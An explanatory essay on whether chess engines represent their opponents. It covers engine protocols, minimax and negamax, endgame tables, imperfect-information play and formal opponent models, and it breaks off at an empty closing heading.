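# Can a chess program know that it has an opponent?

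## What does a chess program receive, compute and return?

A chess program is software that takes a chess position and chooses a move. The first ones, in the 1950s, lost to beginners. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and today free programs on home computers reliably beat the best human players. This strength doesn't show what, if anything, a program represents about its opponent. A person playing chess knows that somebody is sitting opposite, wants to win and will react to what happens. Whether a program could know anything comparable depends first on what information it receives, what it computes from that information and what it returns.

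The *engine* is the part of a chess program that chooses moves. A separate board program usually draws the pieces, keeps the clocks and passes moves to and from the engine. The opposing moves may come from a person, another engine, a script or a random generator. *Controller* is used here as a neutral word for any of these sources.

### Positions, moves and scores

A chess position includes the arrangement of the pieces, whose turn it is, which castling moves remain available, whether a pawn can capture en passant, and a count towards the draw that either side may claim after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. The usual one-line notation, FEN, has a field for each. After White opens by moving the king's pawn two squares, the line ends in `b KQkq - 0 1`. The `b` means that Black is to move, but no field identifies who is playing Black.

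A program can mechanically list every legal move, meaning every move the rules permit in a given position. White has 20 at the start, Black has 20 replies to each, and by the end of White's second turn there are 8,902 possible sequences. This branching set of positions is the *search tree*. No program can follow it from the opening to the end of every game, so an engine that searches must stop somewhere and assign a number, called the *evaluation*, to the positions it has reached.

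Engines traditionally report evaluations in hundredths of a pawn, but the modern figures are based on probabilities. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes a convention under which +1.00 means White has a 50% chance of winning. A related measure, the *expected score*, counts a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so a position with a 30% chance of winning and a 50% chance of drawing is worth 0.55. Expected scores can also be calculated from the players' Elo ratings. If one player is rated *d* points higher than the other, that player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), or about 0.76 for a gap of 200 points. Any such probability depends on how strong the players are assumed to be, even when the program has no information about who is playing.

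### Kinds of program

The oldest design combines a search function with an evaluation function. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing and also finds it in Deep Blue. The search looks ahead, and the evaluation scores the positions where the search stops. A rule called *minimax* then carries the scores back to the present position, assuming that the other side always picks the reply that is worst for the engine. Stockfish, the best-known engine of this type, uses alpha-beta search, a refinement that skips branches that cannot change the result. Its evaluation is a small neural network. For release 19, in 2026, the Stockfish developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a network from the rival Leela project, and measured a gain of up to 44 Elo points over release 18.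 By the formula above, a 44-point gain corresponds to an expected score of about 0.56 against release 18.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with the rules of chess and no human games. It learned by *self-play*, in which a copy of the program controls the other side throughout training, and it adjusted its neural network to the results. The network has two outputs, a probability for each legal move (the *policy*) and an estimate of how the game will end. A tree search then mostly explores moves that the network rates as probable or that have scored well so far. It averages the results found beneath each move, whereas minimax takes the worst case. Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, is an open-source engine built on the published AlphaZero method. Its network takes in the current position and the seven before it, and estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

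Maia instead tries to predict the move a person would make, mistakes included. Its developers trained networks on the online games of human players, grouped by rating. The original versions play the move that the network rates most likely, without searching a tree. A later version takes both players' ratings as inputs.

An endgame table stores the outcome, under best play by both sides, of every position with only a few pieces left. ChessBase's *Engine parameters*, a help page for the engine Komodo, describes the Syzygy tables, which at the time covered positions of up to six pieces, kings included. They give the result (win, draw or loss) and the distance to the next move that resets the fifty-move count. A program can play such endings without error by looking up the position after each of its legal moves and choosing the best entry. This involves no judgement during play, because all the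 replies were calculated when the table was built.

Language models learn to continue text, including records of chess games. Given `1. e4 c5 2.`, a model may continue with `Nf3`. The move is not guaranteed to be legal, because the model has no separate list of legal moves to choose from unless a programmer supplies one. Its input can also include ordinary sentences, such as a description of the person it is playing. The other kinds of chess program cannot receive such sentences, and their input is limited by a much narrower protocol.

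### One exchange between board program and engine

Most engines communicate through the Universal Chess Interface (UCI), a set of short text commands that the *Description of the universal chess interface (UCI)* (2006) defines. The board program first sends a position, either as a FEN line or as the starting position followed by all the moves so far. It then sends `go`, often with a limit on time or depth. The engine calculates and returns a line that begins with `bestmove`.

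Santilli, in *stockfish cli*, typed such an exchange by hand. After setting up the position following White's first move, he sent `go movetime 1000`, which gives the engine one second. Stockfish's last line of output was `bestmove c7c5 ponder g1f3`. The first move is Black's pawn move, which begins the Sicilian Defence. The second is a white knight move, the reply on which the engine proposes to *ponder*, or calculate while the other side's clock is running. To continue the game, Santilli had to send the whole sequence again with the new move at the end: `position startpos moves e2e4 c7c5`. The list uses the same format for both sides, and nothing in it marks `c7c5` as the engine's own choice or `e2e4` as somebody else's.

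The board program adds White's next move to this list, whether a person made it by dragging the mouse or another engine sent it as its `bestmove`. The engine playing Black receives the same text in either case.

A chess engine can also play a whole game without a second engine. *UCI/XBoard engine communication*, the manual for the widely used programming library python-chess, has an example in which Stockfish plays itself at a tenth of a second per move. The code starts one copy of the engine. A loop sends it the board, plays the move it returns, and repeats until the game is over, so the same process chooses moves for both White and Black. UCI doesn't assign the engine a colour for the game; each `go` command tells it to choose a move for whichever colour is next to move in the position.

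Analysis of a game that ended years ago uses the same commands. The worked example in the UCI specification sets up the position after one move by each side, sends `go infinite`, and lets the engine run until the user has seen enough. The engine then returns `bestmove g1f3 ponder d8f6`, again naming a reply to ponder on, although nobody is going to make one. The python-chess manual describes this field as the response "the engine expects", but the search produces it whether or not anyone is playing the other side. The `ucinewgame` command, which announces a different game, is used for a game to play, a game to analyse, or the next position in a test set.

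Some differences between a game and an analysis reach the engine. In a timed game, `go` normally carries both clocks, in thousandths of a second, while an analysis typically has no clocks. An engine could take a second, shrinking clock as a hint that somebody is using it. The hint is weak, because a script can send any clock times it likes, and engines need them anyway to manage their own time. UCI also leaves out much of what accompanies the moves in a game between people. It has no message for a draw offer, and python-chess doesn't tell a UCI engine the result, so when the game ends the engine stops receiving requests for moves.

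### Fields that mention the other side

UCI has one option devoted to the opponent, `UCI_Opponent`, which gives a title, a rating, the word `computer` or `human`, and a name, in that order. Two examples in the specification are `GM 2800 human Gary Kasparov` and `none none computer Shredder`. A second option, `UCI_AnalyseMode`, is false when the engine is playing a game and true otherwise. It exists for engines that behave differently in the two cases, for instance by learning from games they play but not from positions they analyse. Both are optional. *Option*, a later restatement of this part of the protocol, adds that the standard does not specify a rating scale, so the same number may describe players of quite different strength.

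The older XBoard protocol treats the engine more as a participant, giving it a side and distinguishing its clock from the opponent's. *Chess Engine Communication Protocol* (Mann and Muller, 2009) lists the commands `name`, which gives the opponent's name, `rating`, which gives both players' ratings, and `computer`, which means that the opponent is also a chess engine. Other commands pass on draw offers and the result, and the engine can resign or send its opponent a text message. By default, XBoard sends the opponent's name only for games on a chess server. If the engine requests it in local games too, a human opponent's name is the login name on the computer, and an engine's may be the name of its program file.

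An engine's programmers decide how it uses these fields, and they may ignore them altogether. Mann and Muller note that some engines change their playing style on receiving `computer`. Lc0 can adjust its play to a named opponent through a setting called *contempt*, which makes it play as if the other side were a given number of Elo points weaker than itself. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, a user may enter a list of names with a number for each, and the engine compares the list with the contents of `UCI_Opponent`. If a name matches, the engine uses its number. Otherwise, it uses a general value set by the user or, if there is none, a rating advantage that some board programs supply.

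Suppose the list contains `Kasparov=50`. When a board program sends Kasparov's name, Lc0 finds the entry and adjusts its estimates of winning, drawing and losing by an amount that corresponds to 50 points. The result would be the same if the user had written `Table=50` and the board program had sent the word "Table". Nothing in this mechanism connects the name to a man with habits, a reputation and limited time, or the word `human` to the things human players tend to overlook. Any knowledge of Kasparov used to choose the number 50 was the user's. A board program may also send `human` when a script is picking the moves, and an engine that relies on the label will then treat the script as a person.

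Receiving a label falls well short of representing what the label names. An engine can still have access to facts about its opponent, even though these fields contain little, because the moves themselves are evidence. A controller that leaves pieces undefended three times in ten moves has revealed something about itself. Every UCI engine receives the move list, with or without a label, so what matters is whether any part of the program uses that evidence.

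### Three questions about the other side

Whether a program knows that it has an opponent is several questions, and the answers may differ for the same program.

Stockfish does a great deal of *reply calculation*, which means working out which moves the other side could make and what each is worth. It calculates replies in the same way for a live game and for one that finished a century ago.

In this report, a program has an *agent representation* if it models its opponent's moves as coming from something with aims and limited knowledge. In such a model, the opponent would act differently if its situation changed, for example if it had ten seconds left or needed only a draw to win the tournament. Accurate prediction is not enough to establish agent representation, because a program might predict a weak player's blunders from statistics about positions, without representing the player's aims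 or knowledge.

A *grasp of the interaction* between two players includes knowing that they share rules, that each is trying to win, and that each takes the other to be a player. A hunter can predict a deer's movements well by assuming that it has aims and limited knowledge of where he is, without supposing that the deer is playing against him. A chess program might likewise represent the moves it faces as coming from something with a purpose, without representing itself as that player's opponent.

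## Does calculating the other side's replies amount to representing an opponent?

Explanations of minimax usually assume an opponent. Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), which set out the method for computers, describes a player who picks the most favourable line "when the opponent is assumed to be playing to reduce this evaluation". Recent papers keep the assumption. *Minibal* (2026), a paper on game-playing programs, describes minimax as passing values up the tree "under the assumption of optimal play by both sides". Whether a program represents an opponent by running minimax depends on what this assumption adds to the calculation.

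### Minimax step by step

Shannon starts with a program that looks one move ahead. It has an evaluation function *f*, which gives higher numbers to positions that are better for White. Playing White, the program evaluates the position after each legal move and plays the move with the highest score. This method ignores Black's reply. In an exchange of queens, White is a queen ahead between the capture and the recapture, so a program that stops calculating there counts the queen as won.

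Shannon's remedy is a second layer. For each white move *i*, the program lists Black's replies *j*, evaluates the position after each and keeps the lowest score. It then plays the white move whose lowest score is highest:

max over *i* of [ min over *j* of *f*(*i*, *j*) ]

Shannon illustrates this with three white moves and three replies to each. The lowest scores are +1 after the first white move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White plays the first. The program takes a separate minimum for each white move because Black chooses a reply after seeing that move. A search covering two moves by each side has four layers, max min max min, and the program works backwards from the last black move to the first white one.

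The same rule works with expected scores. Suppose a program has two moves. Move A leads to an expected score of 0.55 after every reply. Move B leads to 0.20 after one reply, which refutes it, and to 0.80 after any other. Minimax values A at 0.55 and B at 0.20, so the program plays A. It would still play A if B had one refutation and thirty harmless replies, because the number of harmless replies doesn't affect the minimum.

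A program that uses alpha-beta search may not evaluate the harmless replies. As Plaat explains, a single strong reply is enough to show that a move is worse than an alternative the program has already found, and the search then skips the remaining replies. If the program has valued A at 0.55 and finds the refutation of B first, it drops B immediately. The search has shown that B can go badly, without estimating how often it would or against whom.

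### One function for both sides

Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2025), in *Formal Verification of Minimax Algorithms*, used proof-checking software to test whether search programs of this kind return correct values. This required an exact statement of what a search tree contains. In their definition, each position in the tree has three entries: an evaluation, a colour (+1 for the side that wants high values, −1 for the side that wants low ones) and a list of the positions that can follow. The minimax value of a position is then:

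- its own evaluation, if no positions follow it;
- the largest value among the positions that follow, if its colour is +1;
- the smallest value among them, if its colour is −1.

The colour tells the program whether to take the largest or the smallest value. It has no other role in the rule.

Most engines simplify this further. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024), a paper on training data for the neural networks that engines use to evaluate positions, gives the identity behind the simplification: min(*a*, *b*) = −max(−*a*, −*b*). A program can take the smaller of two numbers by reversing their signs, taking the larger and reversing the sign again. One routine can therefore serve both sides. It is called *negamax*, and Wesselink and colleagues describe it as the de facto standard:

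negamax(*p*) = max over the positions *q* that follow *p* of −negamax(*q*)

Where a line ends, the routine returns the evaluation multiplied by the colour.

To apply negamax to moves A and B, we need a scale on which one side's gain is the other's loss and an even position scores zero. We can get one by doubling the expected score and subtracting 1, which turns 0.55 into +0.10, 0.20 into −0.60 and 0.80 into +0.60. After move A, every reply is worth −0.10 to the other side, so its best score is −0.10. After move B, the refutation is worth +0.60 to the other side and every other reply is worth −0.60, so its best score is +0.60. Reversing the signs gives the program +0.10 for A and −0.60 for B, so it plays A, as before.

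In this form, the other side's value for a position is always the program's own value with the sign reversed, so the two sides can't evaluate the position differently. If the evaluation function overrates knights, the replies in the tree are those of a player who overrates them just as much. Plaat remarks in a footnote that minimax is a kind of self-play because the opponent in the tree uses our own algorithm and is "just as smart as we are".

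### Guarding against the worst

The same numbers can occur in a problem with no second player. Suppose the organiser of a summer concert must choose between a hall and a garden. The hall is worth 0.55 in any weather. The garden is worth 0.20 in a storm and 0.80 otherwise. An organiser who wants to be safe compares the worst outcomes, 0.55 and 0.20, and books the hall.

If she gave the problem to a minimax program, the two venues would replace moves A and B, and the kinds of weather would replace the replies. The program would return the same values and the same choice. The two trees would be equal by the definition of Wesselink and colleagues, who treat two positions as equal whenever their evaluations, colours and subtrees match. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) calls minimax "quite independent of chess", since it applies to any similar two-player game that has an evaluation function.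 The concert example shows that the calculation doesn't depend on a second player either.

A chess player responds to each move, whereas weather doesn't respond to what the organiser does. Even so, the worst weather can differ from one choice to the next. If the hall had no ventilation, its worst case would be a heatwave, while the garden's would still be a storm. A minimising step can therefore give a different "reply" to each move without anything having reacted.

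The organiser wants to limit the damage because she doesn't know what the weather will do, not because she thinks it is trying to ruin her concert. We can read minimax in chess in the same way. An introduction to computer chess from Stanford University notes that "we don't know what the other player will do" and describes minimax as choosing the move with the smallest maximum loss. For Shannon, the minimum expresses an assumption about a hostile player. On the more cautious reading, it is a precaution taken without knowing what the player will do. Both readings lead to the same arithmetic and the same moves, so we can't conclude from either that the program represents a hostile player.

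### Why winning is weak evidence

Game theory gives a reason to doubt that a program has grasped something about strong players just because it keeps beating them. MacTutor's *Mathematics and Chess* describes the games that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo analysed in 1913, which have two players with strictly opposed interests, no chance, and a finite number of positions. Chess is one of these games, and both players can also see the whole board. Shannon explains that every chess position is therefore one of three kinds: White can force a win however Black plays, Black can force a win however White plays, or each side can force at least a draw.

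If minimax gives a move the exact value *v*, then *v* is the lowest result that any reply can bring about, however the other side chooses it. The same holds at each later turn. This guarantee applies against a world champion, a distracted child or another engine. It also applies against the two simplest strategies Shannon mentions, which are playing the first legal move on a numbered list and picking a legal move at random.

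Plaat shows that proving such a guarantee requires only one move at each of the program's own turns, but every possible reply at each of the other side's turns. With ten legal moves in every position and a search of three moves by each side, the full tree has a million final positions, and the proof needs a thousand of them. The proof includes both foolish and brilliant replies and assigns no probability to any of them.

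If chess is a draw with best play, as Shannon thought likely from master games, a program starting from the opening position can win only when the other side makes a mistake. It can win a long series of games without anticipating these mistakes or recording who made them. Suppose, as in Shannon's discussion of perfect play, that an exact evaluation function gives +1 to won positions, 0 to drawn ones and −1 to lost ones. When the other side blunders in a drawn position, the program finds that one of its moves now leads to a position worth +1, and plays it.

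Real engines have no such exact function for most positions. Their guarantee holds only for their own estimates, and a bad estimate at the end of a line can make it worthless. We should therefore credit their wins to the quality of their estimates and the depth of their search. An engine that improves on both will lose less and punish more mistakes, whoever it plays. Shannon played a few games against randomly chosen moves, where there was nobody to outwit, and ordinary good moves were enough to give checkmate, usually in four or five moves.

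### Endgame tables

Endgame tables are the clearest case. Their forerunner is a machine that the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built in 1914, which played king and rook against king by explicit rules and, according to Shannon, forced checkmate whatever its human opponent did. Shannon also imagined a "dictionary" listing the correct move for every chess position, but dismissed it because it would need roughly 10^43 entries.

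Once a game reaches a position in its endgame table, a program only looks up results and calculates no replies. Stockfish calculates far more replies in an ordinary middlegame, where its play is less reliable. If a program represented an opponent because it calculated replies, it would stop representing one when it reached the part of the game it plays perfectly.

The table's makers had to consider every reply when they built it, but a program that consults the table doesn't repeat their work. In some games, even the makers don't need to consider the replies. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. Shannon gives the complete theory, which starts by writing the size of each pile in binary, one under another. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct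 play. With piles of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the middle column contains a single one. Taking two matches from the pile of 3 leaves 001, 100 and 101, in which every column has an even number of ones. A machine can find that move by counting digits, without listing any reply, and can win against anyone by continuing in the same way. Westinghouse built such a machine and exhibited it at the New York World's Fair.

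### When the pieces are hidden

In chess and Nim, both players can see the whole position. Hidden information might change the argument, because the other side's moves would then depend partly on what it can see. In Fog of War chess, each player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and wins by capturing the enemy king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, a program that plays this game. Obscuro won 97 of 100 completed games against people of varying strength, then beat the top-ranked human player by 16 games to 4.

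Obscuro keeps a list of all the positions that fit its observations so far, about 17,000 on average. It samples at most a few hundred of them, builds a search tree from the sample and looks for an approximate *equilibrium*. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each side, where neither side could do better by changing only its own. Obscuro extends the tree and recalculates until its time runs out, then picks a move, sometimes at random from two or three. The randomness matters because an opponent who could predict every move would in effect be playing ordinary chess, with nothing hidden.

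An equilibrium plays the same role in this game as the minimax value does in ordinary chess. History of Information's *Von Neumann & Morgenstern Issue "The Theory of Games and Economic Behavior"* recounts that John von Neumann proved the underlying theorem in a 1928 paper. The theorem states that each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain payoff. When information is hidden, the strategy may have to include random choices, and the guarantee then applies to the average result. Obscuro only approximates such a strategy, and the evidence that its method works is its playing record. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that one of its shortcuts is not guaranteed to be safe in the worst case.

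None of this involves studying the person on the other side. Zhang and Sandholm state that Obscuro "does not know or attempt to model the opponent". They also tested it against random moves, and it won 1,000 games in a row. They accept that the design has a drawback. In one endgame, from a game that Obscuro played against itself, White is slightly behind and can give up material for an even chance of capturing the king at once. Obscuro takes this gamble whoever its opponent is, and it is probably the best choice against a perfect player. White would do better to carry on quietly against a much weaker player, who would probably lose the endgame anyway.

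Unlike Stockfish, however, Obscuro does represent what its opponent can and cannot see. In another game, it bluffed by capturing on a square that it had determined Black was defending. Black could not see the white queen, which might have been protecting the capturing bishop, and so could not recapture without risking a queen. To find moves like this, the program has to group together the positions that would look the same to Black. It even keeps some positions in its tree that it has ruled out, because Black may still think them possible.

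Representing an agent involves representing the limits of its knowledge, and ordinary minimax does nothing like this. Obscuro's tree does, but only by tracking what the rules would let anyone playing Black see. It would group positions the same way whether Black's moves came from the world's best player or from a generator that ignored the board. Hidden pieces make it useful to work out what the other side could know, but this does not require a model of the individual player.

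### How much of an opponent is in the tree?

One can accept all this about individuals and still hold that the tree represents *an* opponent. The tree contains the other side's legal moves, and the search assigns that side an aim opposed to the program's own and selects the moves that best serve it. This is much of what game theorists mean by a rational player. On this view, an engine has a thin representation of a rational opponent, with no name, habits or weaknesses.

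The second layer of a minimax search, which covers the other side's replies, does carry information about what the other side can do. A program that looks only one move ahead will take a queen and overlook the recapture, a mistake that minimax avoids. When the program rejects move B, a commentator who explains that B fails to a particular reply has given the right reason. We can also predict an engine's moves quite well by treating it as an agent that expects the best reply, an approach philosophers call the intentional stance.

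The opponent in a minimax search is a poor likeness of an agent, even a perfectly rational one. Suppose the human player needs only a draw to win a tournament and can choose between two replies. One guarantees a draw, and the other gives the program a 30% chance of winning, a 30% chance of drawing and a 40% chance of losing, for an expected score of 0.45. A sensible player takes the draw, but minimax selects the other reply because 0.45 is less than 0.5. The opponent's only aim in the search is to lower the program's score. Nothing outside the position changes that aim, so the tree contains the same replies with the same values even if the player has ten seconds left on the clock.

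The supposed opponent also looks less far ahead at each successive turn, simply because the search has to stop. In a search of three moves by each side, the program selects the other side's first reply after looking four half-moves beyond it, two by each player, but selects the last reply from the evaluation function alone. Engines reduce this problem with *quiescence search*. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* explains that this method continues unstable lines until no winning tactical moves remain, though the extended lines also have to stop somewhere.

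Negamax also selects the program's own later moves with the same routine that it uses for the replies. If the replies represent a rational opponent, then by the same standard the program's own moves should represent the program to itself as a rational player. When someone uses the engine to analyse an old game, the tree would represent two rational players, neither of whom is playing. A defender of the thin opponent can accept this and say that the tree represents two roles, "whoever has White" and "whoever has Black". That seems to me the most defensible version of the view, but the tree is the same whether or not anyone fills a role, so representing the role cannot amount to representing that somebody is there.

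The defender can also reply that the concert example is different, because the replies in an engine's tree come from the rules of chess and its programmers meant them to stand for a player's moves, whereas the organiser's list stands for weather. This distinction is fair, but it depends on the programmers' intentions and on what the program is connected to, while the calculation is the same in both cases. Game theorists also apply the word "player" to chance, which Zhang and Sandholm's formal definition treats as a player that follows fixed probabilities.

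Shannon describes a game between two perfectly rational players, Mr A and Mr B. They sit down, draw for colours and look at the pieces for a moment. Then one of them resigns, or Mr A offers a draw and Mr B accepts. With Shannon's exact evaluation function, every move in a lost position scores −1, so minimax ranks a trap that most people would fall into no higher than a move that allows immediate checkmate. A human player in a lost position would start to think about the opponent, who may be tired, short of time or inclined to relax when winning.

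## What would a program have to represent for there to be another agent in its model?

To rank a trap above a move that allows immediate checkmate, a program needs to estimate how likely the player is to fall into the trap. Minimax makes no such estimate, because it assumes the player will always choose the reply that the program's own evaluation rates best for them. The program therefore first needs an *opponent model*, a part that predicts the other side's moves separately from the program's own choices.

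### A separate prediction

Jansen (1992), in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, identified three assumptions that chess programmers had taken over from Shannon, mostly without comment: that the situation is symmetric, that the opponent evaluates and searches exactly as the program does, and that the task each turn is to find the objectively best move. Jansen gave up all three. A player can get more from a position than it is worth with best play only if the opponent makes a mistake, so a player who tries to get more must have some idea, explicit or not, of where the opponent is likely to go wrong. For example, a player whose opponent is short of time may complicate the position, assuming that people in a hurry make more mistakes in complicated positions. Jansen notes that this is true only of some opponents.

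Jansen's argument is about trying to cause the opponent's mistakes. A minimax program can still profit from mistakes it did nothing to encourage. Jansen also allows that a player's idea of the opponent may be very faint. A human player may call a position "better" because it gives the other side more chances to go wrong, without realizing that this is the reason. An engine's evaluation function could pick up the same tendency from its training games. A prediction about the opponent counts as separate from the program's own evaluations only if it can change while those evaluations stay the same.

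Take moves A and B again. Move A is worth 0.55 after every reply, while B is worth 0.20 after its refutation and 0.80 after anything else. If the opponent finds the refutation with probability *p*, B is worth

0.20*p* + 0.80(1 − *p*) = 0.80 − 0.60*p*

B is therefore better than A when *p* is below 5/12, or about 0.42. At *p* = 0.30, B is worth 0.62. If a random generator chooses among the refutation and thirty harmless replies, *p* is 1/31 and B is worth 0.78. Minimax plays A in all these cases.

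A program that plays B gives up the minimax guarantee. If it assumes that *p* is 0.30 but the player finds the refutation nine times in ten, B is worth 0.26, less than half as much as A.

Jansen used a simple model to work out how accurate the predictions need to be. A program that knows the exact value of every position chooses between the best move and an inferior one. It predicts whether the opponent will answer each with a mistake, and a proportion ε of its predictions are wrong. If the opponent errs half the time, the program gains by acting on its predictions only when the opponent's typical mistake loses more than 1/(1 − 2ε) times the value the program gives up by playing the inferior move. If a quarter of the predictions are wrong, the mistake must lose more than twice that value. If half are wrong, the predictions carry no information and acting on them never helps. It also doesn't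 help against players who never make mistakes or always make them.

When several moves are equally good against best play, the program risks nothing by choosing the one most likely to provoke a mistake. It will gain on average as long as its predictions are better than chance. Every move in a lost position loses against best play, so a trap is worth setting there.

Jansen tested the idea on people trying to win with king and queen against king and rook. His programs defended with the rook and could look up the exact result of every position in a table. An early version, which could bring its defeat up to three moves closer to try to induce a mistake, did no better than a program that chose randomly among the best moves. Overall, though, people made larger errors on average against a program that predicted their mistakes than against a standard one using the same table.

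### Two evaluation functions

A program can also predict replies by giving the other side an evaluation function of its own. Let *f* be the program's function and *g* the one it attributes to the opponent, with higher values better for the program in both. For each of its moves *i*, the program expects the reply *j* that makes *g*(*i*, *j*) smallest. It then values the move at *f*(*i*, *j*), its own evaluation of the resulting position. This is the basic idea of *opponent-model search*, and minimax is the special case in which *g* and *f* are the same.

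Suppose the refutation of B is a quiet rook move, and another reply wins a pawn. The opponent's assumed evaluation function rates the position at 0.50 after the rook move and 0.35 after the pawn capture. The program predicts the capture, and its own estimate after the capture is 0.80, so it plays B. This kind of search is slower because one strong reply no longer rules a move out, since the opponent may not play it. Jansen cites a result by Korf that a search with two evaluation functions cannot skip as many branches as alpha-beta does.

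Either kind of model can learn from the game. *CogniPlay* (Rautureau and Piette, 2025) traces a 2001 method by Donkers, Uiterwijk and van den Herik back to Jansen's work. The method starts with several ready-made opponent models and infers the mixture that best predicts the moves played. Suppose a program has a model of a careful player, who finds refutations like B's 80% of the time, and one of a hasty player, who finds them 10% of the time. If both are equally probable, *p* is 0.45, B is worth 0.53, and the program plays A. The opponent then misses a refutation of similar difficulty. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the hasty player rises from 0.50 to 0.82. This lowers *p* to 0.23 and raises the value of B to 0.66, so the program takes the risk the next time it faces a similar choice.

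The program now has a separate model of the other side's moves and corrects it from experience, but the concert organiser could model the weather in the same way. If the forecast gives a 30% chance of a storm, the garden is worth 0.62. She could also keep two forecasting models and adjust how much she trusts each one after each day's weather. So something else must distinguish a model of an agent from a good forecast.

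### Aims and knowledge

Rautureau and Piette take a fuller idea of an opponent model from Paul Thagard, who includes the opponent's goals, knowledge and past actions. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) define the difference formally. They start from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty. In a POMDP, a decision-maker who can't see the state of the world directly gives each possible state a probability, revises the probabilities after each observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Other agents' actions appear only as noise in how the world changes.

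Their example is a game with two doors, one hiding a prize worth 10 points and the other a tiger that loses the player 100. Listening uses up 1 point and indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. In a two-player version, a second player faces the same doors, and the tiger may move whenever either player opens one. If the first player treats the second as noise, she assumes a fixed chance that a door opens on each turn and puts less trust in growls she heard earlier. However long they play, she can't learn that the second player always listens twice before opening a door.

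Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's *interactive* POMDP puts the other player into the states themselves:

*IS*ᵢ = *S* × *M*ⱼ

Here *S* is the set of possible states of the physical world, *M*ⱼ is the set of possible models of the other player *j*, and each interactive state in *IS*ᵢ pairs a state from *S* with a model from *M*ⱼ. In chess, the position is known, so the only uncertainty is about which model is right. "This position against someone who overlooks knight forks" and "this position against someone who doesn't" are two different interactive states, and the program gives each a probability. In these terms, minimax has a single model of the other player and gives it a probability of 1, so no blunder could change that probability.

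*M*ⱼ contains two kinds of model. *Subintentional* models predict actions but include no reasons for them. In one, all actions are equally probable, and in another, the other player chooses them with fixed but unknown frequencies. *Intentional* models represent the other player as having beliefs and preferences and choosing rationally. The bare probability *p* = 0.30 and the mixture of careful and hasty players are both subintentional.

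The function *g* is harder to classify. It gives the replies a purpose, but it merges what the player wants with what the player believes about the position. The player in the earlier example needs only a draw to win a tournament, and can choose between a certain draw and a risky reply with a better expected score. A model that stores beliefs and aims separately can predict the draw by keeping its estimates for both replies and changing the aim from "score as many points as possible" to "don't lose". With *g* alone, a programmer would have to supply a new function for every such situation.

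A player's knowledge can be limited in several ways. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi specify what the other player can observe in their models. They suggest that a more complete model could also include processor speed and memory, which would make predictions more accurate but the model more complicated. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) describes the framework as a way to account for "bounded rationality", the limited reasoning ability of real decision-makers. Both chess players see the whole board, so the most important limits are on what a player has noticed or had time to work out.

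### Beliefs about beliefs

An opponent with beliefs may have beliefs about the program. The philosopher Daniel Dennett classifies systems by *orders of intentionality*. A first-order system has beliefs and desires, but none about beliefs and desires. A second-order system also has beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires, whether its own or others'. A player who believes that the black bishop is undefended has a first-order belief. If she believes that Black thinks it is defended, that belief is second-order. A player who leaves a pawn as bait may have a third-order desire, because she wants Black to believe that she hasn't noticed the pawn is under attack.

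Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi define a similar series of levels. At level 0, a player has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other players as noise. At level 1, the player's beliefs also cover level-0 models of the other player, and so on. With *M* models at each level, solving a problem at level *l* means solving on the order of *M*ˡ ordinary ones, so ten models and three levels require about a thousand. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces some of this work by sampling a limited number of beliefs at each level. A program still has to stop at some level, and may then fail to predict an opponent who reasons one level further.

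To represent another agent, a program needs only the lower part of this series. Its model must include a party with beliefs about the board, just as the hunter's model of the deer includes what the deer can smell. That party needn't have any beliefs about the program.

### Planner, random mover or table?

A program with several models of the other side also has to decide which of them fits. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between treating something as an agent and treating it as a mechanism into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* by the goal that its outputs serve. An observer who starts with even odds should then believe that

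P(agent | behaviour) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d)

where *M*_g is the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, give to the observed behaviour, and *M*_d is the probability that the device descriptions give to it.

The test case was a triangle moving on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, the agent descriptions fitted about 940 times better than the device descriptions. A path that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was still classified as an agent's. When the triangle moved along the walls, the device descriptions fitted much better. A rule about turning when there is a wall in front explains that path better than a desire to avoid walls does.

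The same method works for chess moves. Suppose a program has seen ten replies, which came either from a planner who picks with equal probability between the two best moves in each position or from a generator that picks at random from thirty legal moves. If every reply was one of the two best, each has a probability of 1/2 under the first hypothesis and 1/30 under the second. Each reply therefore favours the planner by a factor of 15, and all ten together by 15¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹¹. Even if the program started with odds of a million to one against a planner, it should now be almost certain that there is one.

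But suppose someone had watched the planner beforehand and written a table listing its two preferred moves in each position. A script that picks evenly between the two listed moves would also give each reply a probability of 1/2. We then couldn't use the ten replies to distinguish the table from the planner, and more replies wouldn't help as long as the table covered every position.

An observer may still think the table less likely from the start. Orseau and colleagues consider halving a description's weight for each extra bit needed to write it down, which heavily penalizes long tables. They accept that the result depends on the observer's background knowledge. Someone who knows that a website uses scripted opponents should start from different odds than someone in a chess club.

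An agent description can also be the simpler one for a system that works much like a lookup table. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Without its tree search, the network only reacts to the current position. A full mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts its moves quite well.

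### What would happen if things were different

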